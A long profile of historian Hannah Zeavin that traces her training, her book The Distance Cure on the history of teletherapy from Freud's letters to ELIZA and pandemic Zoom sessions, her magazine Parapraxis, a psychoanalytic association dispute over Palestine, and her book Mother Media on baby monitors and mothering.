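# Hannah Zeavin: historian of technology, psychoanalysis and care

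## Training and early work, to 2018

Hannah Zeavin is an American historian of psychoanalysis, psychology and media who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. People who follow AI ask her about therapy chatbots because she has written the history of an older practice, therapy by letter or telephone. She said she thought her book on teletherapy was why Emily Bender and Alex Hanna (2023) had her on their podcast for *Beware The Robo-Therapist*, an episode about a helpline that tried to replace its volunteers with a chatbot.

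Psychoanalysis is the talking treatment and theory of mind that Sigmund Freud began in Vienna in the 1890s. Its practitioners, called analysts, look for unconscious wishes and conflicts in what a patient says. In Zeavin's work, a medium is anything that carries communication between people, such as a letter, a telephone line, a screen or the consulting room itself. Teletherapy is mental health care provided at a distance through a communication technology. Zeavin told *California* magazine, for its Fall 2021 issue *Should We Bring Them Back*, that she started from the literal meaning of "tele", at a distance, and so counted letters, advice columns and broadcast radio as teletherapy, along with the telephone, email and Zoom.

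### From poetry to Freud

Zeavin's parents are both analysts, and so were most of the older family friends around the dinner table, she told Grace Byron in *Hannah Zeavin Tells Us Why Psychoanalysis Is About More Than Just Daddy Issues*. The part of her childhood she connects most directly with her research is the closed office door behind which a parent saw patients. Analysts' children write a great many memoirs, she told Enya Ettershank in *All Freud's Children with Hannah Zeavin*, and the memoirs often center on such a door. A child who learns that the family has a secret will go after it, and Zeavin called that drive "the impetus for my entire life's work to date."

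In *Composite Case*, an essay on the children of psychoanalysis, Zeavin rejects the stock figure of the overanalysed child and describes her own upbringing as loving, with the ordinary crises. But she did notice a shortage of attention. Her parents seemed to save their most careful observation for their patients, and sometimes came home tired and still preoccupied with them. She writes that at some point she decided not to stay on the wrong side of the consulting-room door.

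Zeavin had by then begun a book about analysts' children, and these recollections may make her route to the subject seem more direct than it was. For years she expected to be a poet. Her parents waived her curfew on nights when she went to a poetry reading, and the Poetry Project in New York held readings three nights a week. By her own account, she was 17 when Hanging Loose Press published her 55-page collection *Circa*; the poets.org entry *Hannah Zeavin* dates it to 2009. The press describes her on its page for the book as a Brooklyn poet studying at Yale.

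Zeavin turned to psychoanalysis while studying cultural history, in a class where her professor, Laura Wexler, had the students look at a set of photographs and read Freud's "Mourning and Melancholia". In that essay Freud compares grief, in which a person slowly gives up someone lost, with melancholia, in which the person turns the reproach meant for the lost one on themselves. Zeavin had absorbed a diluted Freud at home, but this text had nothing to do with her parents, and she found it much harder than it looked. She told Ettershank that she wanted to spend her life understanding that one essay, including how Freud had put it together as a piece of writing. She went to Berlin to learn German, read her way into analytic theory and more or less stopped writing poems. According to her website, she received her BA from Yale in 2012 and her PhD from New York University in 2018.

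### Three fields at NYU

Zeavin did her doctorate in NYU's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication, an unusual place for a historian of psychoanalysis. In an April 2021 interview with Emaline Friedman for the website Mad in America, she said the department let her treat several questions as one problem, including what psychological work media do and how people use them in actual health care.

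Zeavin took questions about practice from the history of psychoanalysis and psychiatry: what clinicians did with patients, who could get treatment, and how a clinician's hunch became accepted knowledge. Fees are a good example. Freud at first wanted analysis to cost as much as seeing a medical doctor, because he thought paying would keep the patient in touch with reality. After the First World War he wanted psychoanalysis to be available to everyone, and analysts ran free clinics until the Nazis' rise destroyed them. Zeavin complained to Ettershank that most people remember only Freud's earlier view.

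Another example is evidence, which Zeavin examines in detail in "Composite Case." From 1902 Freud hosted the Wednesday Society in his apartment, with four followers at first and later seventeen. They had theories about childhood but almost no child patients, so Freud asked his followers to mail him notes on their own children. He also drew on his own household. In *The Interpretation of Dreams*, he used a dream about strawberries that his daughter Anna had at nineteen months as evidence that dreams fulfil wishes. Zeavin concedes the critics' point that a theory about all families came from a small set of middle-class Viennese ones.

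Media theorists ask how the medium changes the effect of a message. The same advice affects a patient differently in a letter, which arrives days late and can be kept for years, than over a telephone, where the voice feels close but is gone when the call ends. Scholars had long noticed that Freud liked to use media as metaphors. He compared memory to a "mystic writing pad", a toy slate that wipes clean but keeps faint traces underneath, and an analyst's listening to a telephone call. Zeavin looked at the equipment itself, as she explained to Charlie Williams in *The Distance Cure*, an interview about her book of the same name. Freud was also treating people by post during the period when he came up with these comparisons.

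This was a familiar kind of question in her department. Luke Stark wrote his dissertation at NYU Steinhardt, the school that houses the department, on how interaction designers borrowed theories of emotion from psychology, up to smartphone apps for tracking moods. Xiaochang Li wrote hers on the history of text prediction, starting with speech recognition research in the 1970s.

Scholars in the remaining field, feminist science and technology studies, examine how gender, race, class and disability affect the making of knowledge and machines, including who makes them and under what conditions. *Introduction to the Inaugural Issue* (2015), from the journal *Catalyst*, describes scientific practices "built out of social hierarchies" and calls for scholars to imagine better arrangements as well as criticise existing ones. Zeavin told Friedman that the field was "deeply at the center of how I was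 trained." When she applies it to therapy, she focuses mostly on labour. Over the twentieth century, the person doing the listening was more and more often a woman. Zeavin connects this change with what she calls the "Uberization" of therapy, the movement of therapists onto app-based platforms.

### "The Communication Cure"

Zeavin told Williams that her subject came from simply combining two interests, one in the history of technology and an older one in mental health care. She asked what a history of therapy through media would look like, and found little earlier work to build on. A few psychoanalysts had written about telephone sessions in the 1980s, and clinicians had more recently taken up Skype.

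The dissertation's title, "The Communication Cure", plays on "the talking cure", an old name for psychoanalysis. NYU Humanities' page *Hannah Zeavin*, from her time as a doctoral fellow there, gives the subtitle as "Tele-Therapy 1890-2015" in the project line but has "1890-2017" in the paragraph beneath it. The most likely explanation is that she moved the end date forward as she wrote. The paragraph mentions her work for *Catalyst*, where she became managing editor in the summer of 2016, so it probably dates from then or later.

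The central claim of her dissertation was that teletherapy "is at least as old as psychoanalysis itself" and did not begin with Skype and smartphone apps. She repeated the claim in nearly the same words in *The Distance Cure* (2021), the book that grew out of the dissertation.

In her later accounts of the argument, Zeavin relies mainly on two episodes from Freud's career. One is his attempt at self-analysis in the 1890s, which he carried out largely in letters to his best friend, Wilhelm Fliess, who lived in Berlin. Zeavin told Friedman that this was "just a tele-analysis", with Freud as his own first distant patient.

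The other is the case of "Little Hans", whose real name was Herbert Graf. Herbert was five, afraid of horses and unwilling to leave the house, so he could not come to Freud's office for regular sessions. His father, Max Graf, who belonged to Freud's circle, wrote down what the boy said and did and posted the notes to Freud. Freud interpreted them and wrote back, telling Max what to say to his son and how to say it, and Max did so. Freud saw the boy in person only once during the treatment.

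The Hans case is the stronger example of treatment at a distance, because it had a patient with a complaint and a doctor who was somewhere else. But it dates from 1908, more than a decade after psychoanalysis began. Teletherapy is as old as psychoanalysis only if Freud's letters to Fliess count as therapy, which is easier to dispute. Fliess was Freud's friend, not his analyst, and Freud acted as both analyst and patient. A reader who doesn't consider the self-analysis in those letters therapy will date teletherapy somewhat later than Zeavin does.

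The answer also depends on how teletherapy is defined. Zeavin told Williams that Freud's use of the post was a precursor to "true teletherapy", and she reserved the word for therapy by telecommunications. In *California* magazine that same year, she included letter writing in the definition. Her claim is therefore either that Freud's letters were a precursor to teletherapy or that they were an example of it. Both versions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the smartphone created therapy at a distance, which her dissertation disputed.

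Age is not evidence of quality, and Zeavin does not treat it as such. "Composite Case" reviews the faults historians have found in the Hans treatment. Freud had earlier treated the boy's mother and had urged the unhappy couple to have a baby, who was Herbert. He also badly wanted a real child whose case would support his theory of the Oedipus complex, the idea that a young child desires one parent and sees the other as a rival. Herbert did get better, by all accounts. These faults have little to do with the mail, since Freud would have had the same conflicts of interest if he had seen the boy every day.

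### Journals and a hotline

Zeavin did a good deal of editing during her doctorate. The journal *Catalyst: Feminism, Theory, Technoscience* published its first issue in the autumn of 2015. Mara Mills, a professor in Zeavin's department, was one of the founding editors, and the department pays for a summer research assistant at the journal each year. In the spring of 2016, in its *Introduction* (2016) to the second issue, the editorial board thanked Zeavin for her help and welcomed her as managing editor for that summer.

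The job included editorial and technical work as well as correcting proofs. Of the two graduate students who had managed the journal before her, Cristina Visperas handled submissions and peer review, and Monika Sengul-Jones built the website. The board ran *Catalyst* on its own server, independently of commercial publishers, and considered producing a journal to be research in itself.

One article in the issue Zeavin helped with, by Marisa Brandt, was close to Zeavin's own subject. Brandt had studied Bravemind, a virtual reality system that the US military uses to treat veterans for trauma. According to the board's summary, she found that authority in the session shifted from the therapist, usually a woman and a civilian, to the system. She also found that the system trained veterans to control their emotional reactions, although its promoters offered it as a way to share memories of war.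 Brandt was asking roughly the same questions about a headset that Zeavin was asking about the letter and the telephone, but she paid more attention to who loses standing when the technology is introduced.

NYU Humanities also lists Zeavin as assistant editor of the journal *Public Culture* and of *Public Books*. Her other managing editorship, at *The Psychoanalytic Quarterly*, is harder to date. She told Friedman in April 2021 that she "used to" hold it. The NYU list omits it, so she may have started only late in her doctorate or after it. The job put her among clinicians. The *Quarterly*'s publisher describes it as the oldest free-standing psychoanalytic journal in North America, with a strong clinical focus and no allegiance to a single school.

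Zeavin gained practical experience of care at a distance on a rape crisis hotline in the San Francisco Bay Area. Before taking a call, she trained in person for four months, many hours a week, including on how to help callers at risk of suicide. California requires 40 hours of training before a volunteer may work with survivors of sexual assault, and individual centres add their own requirements, according to a woman at one centre who spoke to Mission Local. Zeavin described her training on Bender and Hanna's podcast in 2023, after Bender read out a charity executive's statement that volunteers on the charity's helpline had no crisis training. Zeavin said she did not know that helpline's policies, but that volunteers are often very well prepared.

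Zeavin continued her hotline work after finishing her doctorate. In April 2021 she told Friedman that she had volunteered "on and off" for about six years, which puts the start around 2015 and the end some time after 2018. NYU Humanities' page, from the middle of that period, lists her as a volunteer state-certified crisis counsellor.

She also told Friedman that the hotline had "deeply inflected" her approach as a scholar. As a small example, she cited the end of *The Distance Cure*, which refers to *The Shockwave Rider*, John Brunner's science fiction novel about a society under total government control. People in the novel can call a service named Hearing Aid, where an operator listens for as long as they want to talk or scream and does not answer back. Zeavin said the service worked a lot like the hotlines she knew, which might be why it had stayed with her.

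## The Distance Cure: a history of therapy at a distance

MIT Press published *The Distance Cure* in August 2021, when many patients had spent more than a year seeing their therapists on a screen. Zeavin had finished everything but the coda before the pandemic. Her argument starts with Freud's early practice, when he treated patients by hypnosis and laid his hands on them as part of it. Zeavin told Williams that therapy has involved distance ever since Freud stopped touching patients and relied on talk, even when both people are in the same room.

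The couch adds to that distance because the patient lies facing away from the analyst. According to *Group Work*, a review in The Point, Zeavin thinks this is useful. Analysts want patients to develop a transference, in which they direct feelings from earlier relationships at the analyst, and it is easier to imagine things about someone out of sight. Benjamin Wurgaft adds in Bookforum's *The Interpretation of Screens* that Freud called the couch a remnant of hypnosis. Freud's break with hypnosis was therefore less complete than Zeavin's summary suggests, although he did stop touching patients.

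Zeavin sees therapy as a triad of patient, therapist and medium, where most therapists see a pair. The medium carries speech across the distance between patient and therapist. On the telephone it is the line, and in an office it is the room, the fixed hour, the fee and the seating, which therapists together call the frame. So in her account, the telephone only replaces an existing medium, rather than intruding on a pair.

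Zeavin gives two reasons therapists overlooked this. One is habit, since media help a treatment along "and then are put out of mind", a line Elizabeth Ellcessor quotes in her *Book Review* for *Catalyst*. The other is concern for reputation. Zeavin told Williams that the picture of therapy as a pure meeting between two people helped Freud and his followers fend off charges of charlatanism.

The last step in Zeavin's argument is that "distance is not the opposite of presence; absence is." A volunteer on a telephone line may listen more closely from miles away than an analyst in the same room. Danielle Carr, who reviewed the book for The Nation in 2022 (*The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*), notes that Zeavin does not name her opponents, but takes this as a reply to Sherry Turkle, the MIT scholar who argued that talking through machines had damaged something essential in human relations.

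Zeavin uses the term "distanced intimacy" for the closeness that a particular medium makes possible between people who are apart. They have to overcome the distance to feel close, but it also remains as a "shield enabling safe disclosure". Arribas-Ayllon (2023), in *Caring through things at a distance*, distinguishes distanced intimacy from telepresence, the sensation of being somewhere else. A caller can feel close to a listener in another city while still knowing that she is in her own kitchen, which may be why she can talk.

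### Little Hans by post

Herbert Graf, Freud's "Little Hans", feared that a horse would bite him if he went outside, so to reach a consulting room he would have had to overcome the fear that needed treating. Letters between Freud and the boy's father, Max, made it possible to treat him without that trip. Zeavin writes that the letters dissolved the walls of the consulting room, as later kinds of teletherapy would for people who could not leave the house.

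Max is hard to place in the triad because he spoke for Freud, took notes for both sides, and was also the parent whom, on Freud's theory, the boy saw as a rival. Nearly everything Freud knew about the case came through Max. Zeavin told Williams that Freud's letters show him trying to make the distance less intrusive, and she connects this with his fantasies about telepathy, which would need no medium.

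Carr thinks the case is a problem for Zeavin. She cites a 1963 paper whose author went through Max's transcripts and found that he had prompted his son's answers. At one point Max suggested that Herbert had wanted his mother to drop his baby sister in the bath and kill her, so that he could have his mother to himself. The boy distractedly agreed, and Freud gladly took this as support for his theory. Carr asks whether some forms of mediation are worse than others, and how anyone can tell which.

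The question is fair, since a doctor in the room might have noticed that the child was barely listening. But Max wrote down his own leading questions, leaving evidence that treatment in an office rarely does. Freud could read them, though he raised no objection, and a critic could still find them 55 years later.

The book's other opening case, Freud's self-analysis in letters to Wilhelm Fliess, is less well documented. Most scholars take the letters as reports of work Freud did alone. Zeavin argues that the analysis took place in the writing, with Fliess as the object of Freud's transference. Wurgaft finds this intriguing but thinks only a closer reading of the surviving letters could establish it. Zeavin mentions in *Protective Distance*, her reply in Somatosphere to scholars who had discussed the book, that Freud burned the letters he got from Fliess. This makes it hard to say what Fliess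 contributed.

### Radio and the telephone

Zeavin identifies a different kind of distanced intimacy in each later medium. In broadcasting it is "mass intimacy", in which one speaker addresses thousands of strangers and each can feel personally spoken to. Freud made a short BBC broadcast defending psychoanalysis in 1938, and during the Second World War the English psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott gave radio talks for mothers raising children alone because of the war. The chapter also covers The Voice of Fighting Algeria, a station that supported the revolt against French rule, and American call-in programmes such as Laura Schlessinger's, on which she preached family values to distressed callers.

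Carr admired the range of this chapter but often could not tell which programmes Zeavin would endorse. Radio served both an anticolonial revolt and American social conservatism, so the medium alone cannot explain what a broadcast did for its listeners. Ellcessor objects that the chapter pays too little attention to large national differences in how the radio industry worked. Evidence from the audience is also scarce. Some fan letters to Winnicott survive, but Zeavin concedes in her Somatosphere reply that nobody can fully reconstruct what listeners experienced.

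The crisis hotline volunteer is an "intimate stranger" who listens and reveals nothing personal. Neither party knows who the other is. The call logs of one suicide hotline had ended up in a public archive, which gave Zeavin more evidence than she was comfortable with. She doubted that anyone who called in the 1970s had expected the logs to become public in their lifetime. In Somatosphere's *Seeing and Unseeing*, Carmine Grimaldi quotes her describing the work as "seeing documents and then working to unsee them".

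### Programs and auto-intimacy

In her fourth chapter, Zeavin turns from letters, broadcasts and hotlines, which all have a person at the other end, to cases where there is nobody. She calls this relation "auto-intimacy", a "closed circuit of self-communication" in which a person uses an object or device to make contact with themselves. Her examples include diaries, mood-tracking apps and computer programs. She also covers the psychologist Charles Slack's experiments with people who talked alone into a tape recorder.

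The most famous of the programs is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described in a 1966 paper. ELIZA contained no knowledge of psychology. It ran on a script, a separate list of language rules, and the best-known script, DOCTOR, caricatured the style of the therapist Carl Rogers, who reflected clients' statements back to them. Each rule linked a keyword to a pattern and some reply templates. ELIZA searched the typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one, changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and inserted the pieces into a template. When it found no keyword, it could use a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

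The podcast 99% Invisible broadcast part of the conversation that Weizenbaum published. A woman complains that men are all alike, and ELIZA responds, "In what way?" She explains that her boyfriend made her come, and the reply is "Your boyfriend made you come here?" Near the end, in the portion that appears as Weizenbaum's *Talking Cure*, she types "Bullies." ELIZA has no rule for that word, so it uses her earlier phrase about the boyfriend, which it had stored for such cases, to produce a question about whether bullies have anything to do with him. The connection looks shrewd, but the reader supplies all of the insight. The conversation is also a fair sample of the program's output. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team got the original code running again and, using the 1966 script, reproduced the published dialogue except in two places.

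According to Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people and machines converse and how they misinterpret each other. He had not set out to build a therapist, or even a chatbot. He chose the therapist's office as the setting because the program's ignorance would not be obvious there. If a psychiatrist asks a patient to talk about the San Francisco fishing fleet, the patient doesn't conclude that the psychiatrist knows nothing about it.

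People confided in ELIZA anyway. Weizenbaum liked to tell how he had asked his secretary to try it while he looked over her shoulder. After two or three exchanges she asked him to leave the room.

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, thought such a program could treat people. He was a friend of Weizenbaum's and had advised him on the programming tools used in ELIZA. Colby had worked at a large, underfunded state hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month, and even a crude program seemed worth having by comparison. When therapists insisted that change required a live, warm human in the room, he answered that this was opinion, not fact.

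Weizenbaum was appalled by the idea of a computer replacing a therapist and called it "perverse". He thought a meaningful conversation needed someone on the other side who contributed to it. He wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause "delusional thinking in quite normal people". The historian Pamela McCorduck told 99% Invisible that Weizenbaum attacked Colby at professional meetings and said Colby deserved punishment.

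Colby and Weizenbaum were partly arguing about different things. Colby claimed that patients might get better, which a trial could test, but a successful trial would not have answered Weizenbaum's objection that patients were talking to no one. Colby also had little success to report. Carr describes SHRINK, a program Colby built at Stanford to process patients during hospital intake. When one user typed "I hate you, you stupid machine", SHRINK replied "What don't you like about me." Colby wrote that almost everyone who tried it ended up annoyed and frustrated.

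Zeavin differs from both men in arguing that a person who confides in a program is mainly in a relationship with themselves, which the program makes possible. Someone who keeps a diary can benefit from writing in it without believing that the notebook understands. The secretary need not have been deluded either, since she may just have wanted her employer to stop reading what she typed.

Zeavin does not dismiss this relation. Ellcessor reports that in some of the chapter's cases people enjoyed automated help more than a therapist's, and that it even worked better, because they could imagine themselves truly anonymous and attend only to themselves. But Zeavin also thinks something is lost, and she explains it with a contrast described in The Point. A relationship with a therapist is an "as-if" relationship. A patient may treat the therapist as if he were a disappointing father, and the two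 of them can then look at what happened. Programs based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured and usually short treatment for changing habits of thought, offer an "if-then" relationship, in which if the patient has a certain problem, then the program offers a certain exercise. The patient learns to rely on their own homework and never has to depend on another person. Such dependence can be frightening, but it was much of the purpose of the older treatment. Zeavin adds that makers of automated therapy design it to be enjoyable. In a passage about an app with a cartoon penguin, she calls that enjoyment "a way of being intimate with the self".

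ELIZA blurs this contrast. Its code consisted only of if-then rules, yet the woman in the published dialogue told it, "You are like my father in some ways." An analyst would recognise the start of a transference, and might have replied as ELIZA did, "What resemblance do you see". But the program could not return to the comparison later and work out with her what it meant.

Colby kept going, and in 1991 he released Overcoming Depression, a program for home computers meant to make patients "experts in their own depression", a phrase that nearly sums up auto-intimacy. The National Institute of Mental Health stopped funding it after a few years. Colby predicted that private investors would fund the work once they saw "how much money can be made from conversing computers."

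Auto-intimacy also poses a problem for Zeavin's main claim. David Tuller, in MindSite News' *Can Virtual Therapy Meet Our Need for Intimacy?*, observes that a program turns the triad into a pair with only one live participant. If therapy always has three parties, then either the patient is also acting as the therapist or the exchange isn't therapy. Freud's self-analysis is a precedent for a patient who does both, although Freud was writing to Fliess, who read his letters and replied.

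### Online therapy and the pandemic

In the 1960s and 1970s many people expected computers to replace therapists. By the 1990s computers were mostly connecting patients with human therapists and with each other, through university message boards, email and "cyber clinics". California produced the first regulatory framework for this in 1996. Zeavin treats the typed sessions as a genre of their own rather than as diluted speech. One drawback was that a therapist reading an email could not see whether the patient was drunk or had washed that week.

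Being unseen made therapy possible for some patients. Zeavin told Williams about a woman who had been in close contact with her therapist online for years before coming to the office at the therapist's urging. She could not do the work face to face, and they immediately went back to the computer. Tuller describes what may be the same patient, a woman who found written messages easier than the telephone. Zeavin says that speech inhibited the woman and that the written version was "potentially a lifesaver". Her story shows that distance doesn't always weaken therapy, but we can't tell from it how many patients are like her, and those who tried online therapy and gave up are less likely to appear in a history of it.

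The pandemic put almost everyone in this woman's position, whether or not it suited them. In the coda, dated June 2020, Zeavin describes therapists moving their whole practices to the telephone and the screen. She told Williams that some hated it, while others were surprised by how much closer they felt to patients, whose faces were now always in close-up and who took calls in their cars and bathrooms.

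Arribas-Ayllon heard similarly mixed accounts from 25 British therapists he interviewed between August and October 2020. Where the arrangements were stable, therapists found new ways of relating to clients. Those who worked for charities often struggled more. An addiction counsellor in South Wales said that losing face-to-face contact had cost him 60% of his tools and that more of his clients had relapsed, though he also blamed the lockdown itself. Because the study interviewed only therapists, it records their impressions of how patients fared, not the patients' own.

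One patient, the reviewer for The Point, did publish an account. He was in group therapy because he had trouble relating to other people, and his group moved first to the telephone and then to Zoom. The distance that helped the online patient to speak also let members of this group hide, by sitting back from the camera or doodling out of sight, and they became too polite to challenge one another. Zeavin values remote therapy partly because it can teach people to tolerate being alone, but the reviewer writes that members of his group found being alone easy.

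### Reception

The American Psychoanalytic Association gave *The Distance Cure* its 2022 Courage to Dream Book Prize. Zeavin was already working for the association's journal in 2021, but the award is still notable because the book rejects the idea that therapy in the consulting room is uniquely pure. Zeavin's website also lists the book as Richard Seymour's choice for best book of 2021 in the *New Statesman*.

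Ellcessor praised Zeavin for focusing on intimacy rather than physical closeness, and for recovering histories that scholars of media and of therapy had both neglected. She thought the book had too little on the institutions around therapy, such as licensing and insurance, and noted that it mostly covers Western, English-speaking countries. In Somatosphere's *Media Medica*, Jeremy Greene, a historian of telemedicine, likewise described both Zeavin's book and his own as American or "at best 'North Atlantic'" in scope. Tuller wanted to hear more from patients and found the prose hard to read.

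Carr's objection is the most fundamental. She accepts that Zeavin has refuted physical presence as the test of good therapy, and asks what the new test should be. Her example is therapists' qualifications. Relaxing the requirements would let more people get help, often from someone who shares their background, but would also make it easier for swindlers to practise, while tightening them would make help scarce. Zeavin acknowledged the problem when she told Friedman that worse care may go to already vulnerable communities in the name of access, but she offers no general rule for deciding when a cheaper or more distant service is good enough.

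Zeavin argues that distance is present in all therapy but is not always literal. In teletherapy it is literal, because the two people are in different places and a technology has to connect them. The word "teletherapy" therefore still marks a distinction, even though all therapy passes through a medium. The practical differences are large, from what a therapist can see to who can attend at all. But the argument removes the assumption that in-person therapy is unmediated. It also means that a comparison between "remote" and "in-person" therapy is too coarse to show much, because a letter and a video call differ from each other about as much as either differs from a session in an office.

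Zeavin told Williams that she was "in no way evangelising teletherapy", and that some of the therapies she studied did harm. In the Somatosphere reply she says she wrote against the idea that contact across a distance is always less useful. The online patient's case is enough to support her objection. She went further with Williams, saying the history shows that teletherapy "certainly is not lesser, but configured quite differently". Supporting that claim would require comparing how patients fared, which isn't possible in a history built from letters, call logs and a few case studies. Wurgaft thought she was wise not to ask in the book whether teletherapy is as good as meeting in person, because nobody can answer that without first defining mental health.

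## Academic posts, Parapraxis and Mother Media, 2021 to 2026

When *The Distance Cure* came out in 2021, Zeavin was a lecturer in Berkeley's history department, according to her profile at Columbia University's Center for the Study of Social Difference. She then moved to Indiana University as an assistant professor of informatics, her title in Public Books. She had taught there "this past year", probably 2022–23, according to *Thinking with Freud*, an Indiana Public Media radio interview from around the time her magazine's first issue appeared.

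By August 2024, she was back at Berkeley as an assistant professor of the history of science, in the history department and the Berkeley Center for New Media, according to her contributor's note from that month at The New York Review of Books. The author's note to Zeavin's *A Peer Among Friends*, published in December 2025, lists her as an associate professor, a rank that usually brings tenure. Her website still has the older title.

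### The Psychosocial Foundation and Parapraxis

In 2021 Zeavin also co-founded the Psychosocial Foundation, an educational nonprofit in Oakland, California, for people who want to study psychological life together with its social and political conditions. It publishes Parapraxis, a print magazine with Zeavin as founding editor. The magazine's editors are all volunteers. A parapraxis is a Freudian slip, and the editors planned to end every issue with a piece on a blunder by Freud or his followers. The foundation also offers lectures, short courses and a twice-yearly seminar.

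Parapraxis is openly on the left and follows no single psychoanalytic school. Its founders noticed that there were plenty of literary and leftist magazines, but no popular one devoted to psychoanalytic thinking. The contributing editors include literary theorists, artists, clinicians and political organisers, and Byron names Jacqueline Rose and Joy James among the writers it has attracted. *Club Freud*, New York magazine's report on the launch party, describes a mostly young crowd of writers, academics and analysts. The deputy editor, Alex Colston, wore a slip printed with Freud's face.

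Zeavin is ambivalent about this revival. She told Byron that a return to psychoanalysis was under way and reached well beyond Freud, but that the field "remains so violently conservative in its US mainstream iterations." In her view, the profession keeps asking people to forget its more radical history. In "Composite Case", Zeavin argues that psychoanalysis presented itself as conservative because its early radicalism was so badly received. Analysts also sold treatment mostly to the wealthy. Until 1988, the American Psychoanalytic Association refused to train psychologists and social workers, which restricted the work to psychiatrists and kept many women out.

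She illustrates the clinical side of the problem with a patient who arrives late because the second of two trains broke down. A traditional analyst would call the lateness "resistance", an unconscious effort to avoid the treatment, and would set the train aside as external. After the George Floyd protests of 2020, many American analysts took what they called a "social turn" and began to count such things as part of the patient's life, along with the fact that the analyst had driven to work. The two readings are compatible, because a patient can depend on a bad train line and still be relieved to miss ten minutes of the session.

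### The dispute over Palestine

Zeavin thinks the social turn ended when it reached Palestine. She told Byron that psychoanalysis had "failed at this task so utterly" on that subject and then "shut the door violently". Her main example is Lara Sheehi, a Lebanese clinical psychologist and co-author of *Psychoanalysis Under Occupation*. Zeavin wrote about Sheehi's case in *How the Palestine Exception Made One Professor Lie Down*, published in Truthdig. The "Palestine exception" is the charge that liberal institutions defend free speech on every subject except Palestine.

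In January 2023 StandWithUs, a pro-Israel group, filed a federal civil rights complaint against George Washington University, where Sheehi taught. It alleged that she had discriminated against Jewish and Israeli students in a required diversity course and retaliated when they complained. Sheehi denied this. In late March the university published the findings of an outside firm, which had found no evidence of discrimination or retaliation.

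Before those findings came out, the American Psychoanalytic Association's programme committee had put Sheehi on a panel about psychoanalysis in wartime for the June conference. According to Zeavin, the association's president, Kerry Sulkowicz, first welcomed the choice but reversed himself the next day, citing security, although the conference would be online. After weeks of argument and many resignations, the remaining committee members voted to hold no programme if it meant excluding her. The leadership disbanded the committee on March 22, and Sheehi resigned from the association the same day. When the university cleared her four days later, Sulkowicz reinstated the committee, and within about two days he had resigned too.

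In an email that Zeavin quotes, the leaders said that some of them were uncomfortable with a speaker who had made what some believed were "statements that may constitute hate speech", and that members wanted more clinical sessions and fewer on applied topics. Zeavin has a good reply to the second reason, since Sheehi was going to present the treatment of a patient in Palestine, which is clinical work by any ordinary definition. She concludes that the leaders used the complaint as a pretext, and that the social turn had only ever been "a temporary adaptation".

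Zeavin discloses that she has close ties to these events. Donald Moss, who chaired the committee, is her stepfather. Her mother, Lynne Zeavin, helped organise and moderate an earlier panel that the complaint cited, and Zeavin herself signed two letters supporting Sheehi. These ties probably explain how she knows so much about private conversations, but they are also a reason to treat her account of the leaders' motives with caution.

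Others in the field see the opposite danger. Mills (2024), in *Moral Crisis in Psychoanalysis*, objected that the profession was tolerating hatred of Israel. Burston and Nelson (2023), in *Under Siege*, also described American psychoanalysis as in crisis, but their concern was political activism within it. Both pieces predate Zeavin's essay, so neither is a direct answer to it. The university's findings don't settle the disagreement, because they concerned discrimination and retaliation against students, while the association's leaders had also objected to Sheehi's public statements. The complaint quoted tweets in which she called Israelis racist and Zionists "unhinged". Zeavin says the complaint took them out of context.

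The argument has since spread to the International Psychoanalytical Association. An article in Parapraxis accuses the association of staying silent on Israel and Palestine for decades, until it issued a statement condemning Hamas on October 8, 2023. In March 2026 the Palestine Mental Health Networks, whose members come from 23 countries, urged colleagues to resign from the association over its silence on what they call the genocide in Gaza. Mondoweiss published their appeal as *Psychoanalysts are resigning from the International Psychoanalytical Association over its anti-Palestinian double standard* (2026).

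### Mother Media

MIT Press published *Mother Media: Hot and Cool Parenting in the Twentieth Century* in April 2025. According to Zeavin's page on the book, the Society for the History of Technology gave the project its Brooke Hindle Award in 2021, when the working title was "Mother's Little Helpers".

The book grew out of her reading for *The Distance Cure*. Zeavin told Byron that she had read a lot of bad mid-century psychiatry, psychoanalysis and paediatrics, and noticed that from about 1939 people who agreed on nothing else described mothers in the same way. Behaviourists, who explained conduct by conditioning, wrote of a mother's inputs and a child's outputs. Psychoanalysts wrote of a "maternal matrix". Both treated the mother as what Zeavin calls a medium, assuming that everything reached the child through her and that she alone was responsible for the result.

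Meanwhile, researchers in the new field of media studies began judging media as if they were mothers, asking whether films, and later comics and television, overexcited children or neglected them. Cleveland Review of Books' *Haunted Mediums* quotes Zeavin's remark that people came to see media "as having the same qualities as a bad mother". So the habits of blaming mothers and blaming media developed together, and people still tend to blame both at once. Zeavin gives the example of a worn-out mother in an airport, where onlookers disapprove of the noise and then of the iPad she hands her child.

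The nanny links the two halves of Zeavin's argument. In the nineteenth century, families that could afford a nurse accepted her as a stand-in for the mother. By the 1920s, paediatricians, psychologists and women's magazines were telling them that a good family relied only on itself. Protean's *The Parent Test* describes a similar change among theorists, from Freud, who wrote about nannies without mentioning that they were paid, to Melanie Klein and Jean Piaget, who left them out altogether. Babies still needed as much care as before, and manufacturers offered playpens, high chairs and monitors to help with it. Zeavin insists that the real unit was always "carer-baby-technology", rather than mother and baby alone. This unit closely resembles the triad in her first book.

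### The Radio Nurse

The Zenith Radio Nurse, which went on sale in 1938, was the first baby monitor. A white metal microphone called the Guardian Ear stayed with the baby and transmitted to a loudspeaker, the Radio Nurse itself, in the room where the parents were. The set could pick up very quiet sounds. Damage's *The Guardian That Never Sleeps* reports that the service manual recommended holding a watch to the microphone and tuning the set until the ticking came through in the other room.

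Zenith hired the sculptor Isamu Noguchi to design the casing. He shaped the loudspeaker as a head with a grille for a face. M+'s *Radio Nurse and Guardian Ear* traces this form to a nurse's wimple and a kendo mask. The Henry Ford, an American museum, attributes the original idea to Zenith's president, Eugene McDonald, who was concerned for his daughter and had rigged up microphones and receivers to listen for her. In Zeavin's account, McDonald was on his yacht in the middle of the Depression and wanted his wife free to entertain at one end while the baby slept at the other.

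Zeavin also connects the device with the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932. Suspicion fell on the servants, and a maid killed herself the day before investigators cleared her. Families who had followed the case had a new reason to fear the person they paid to sit near the crib. The monitor, which took its name from the nurse and its shape from her headdress, let them listen to the baby without bringing an outsider into the house.

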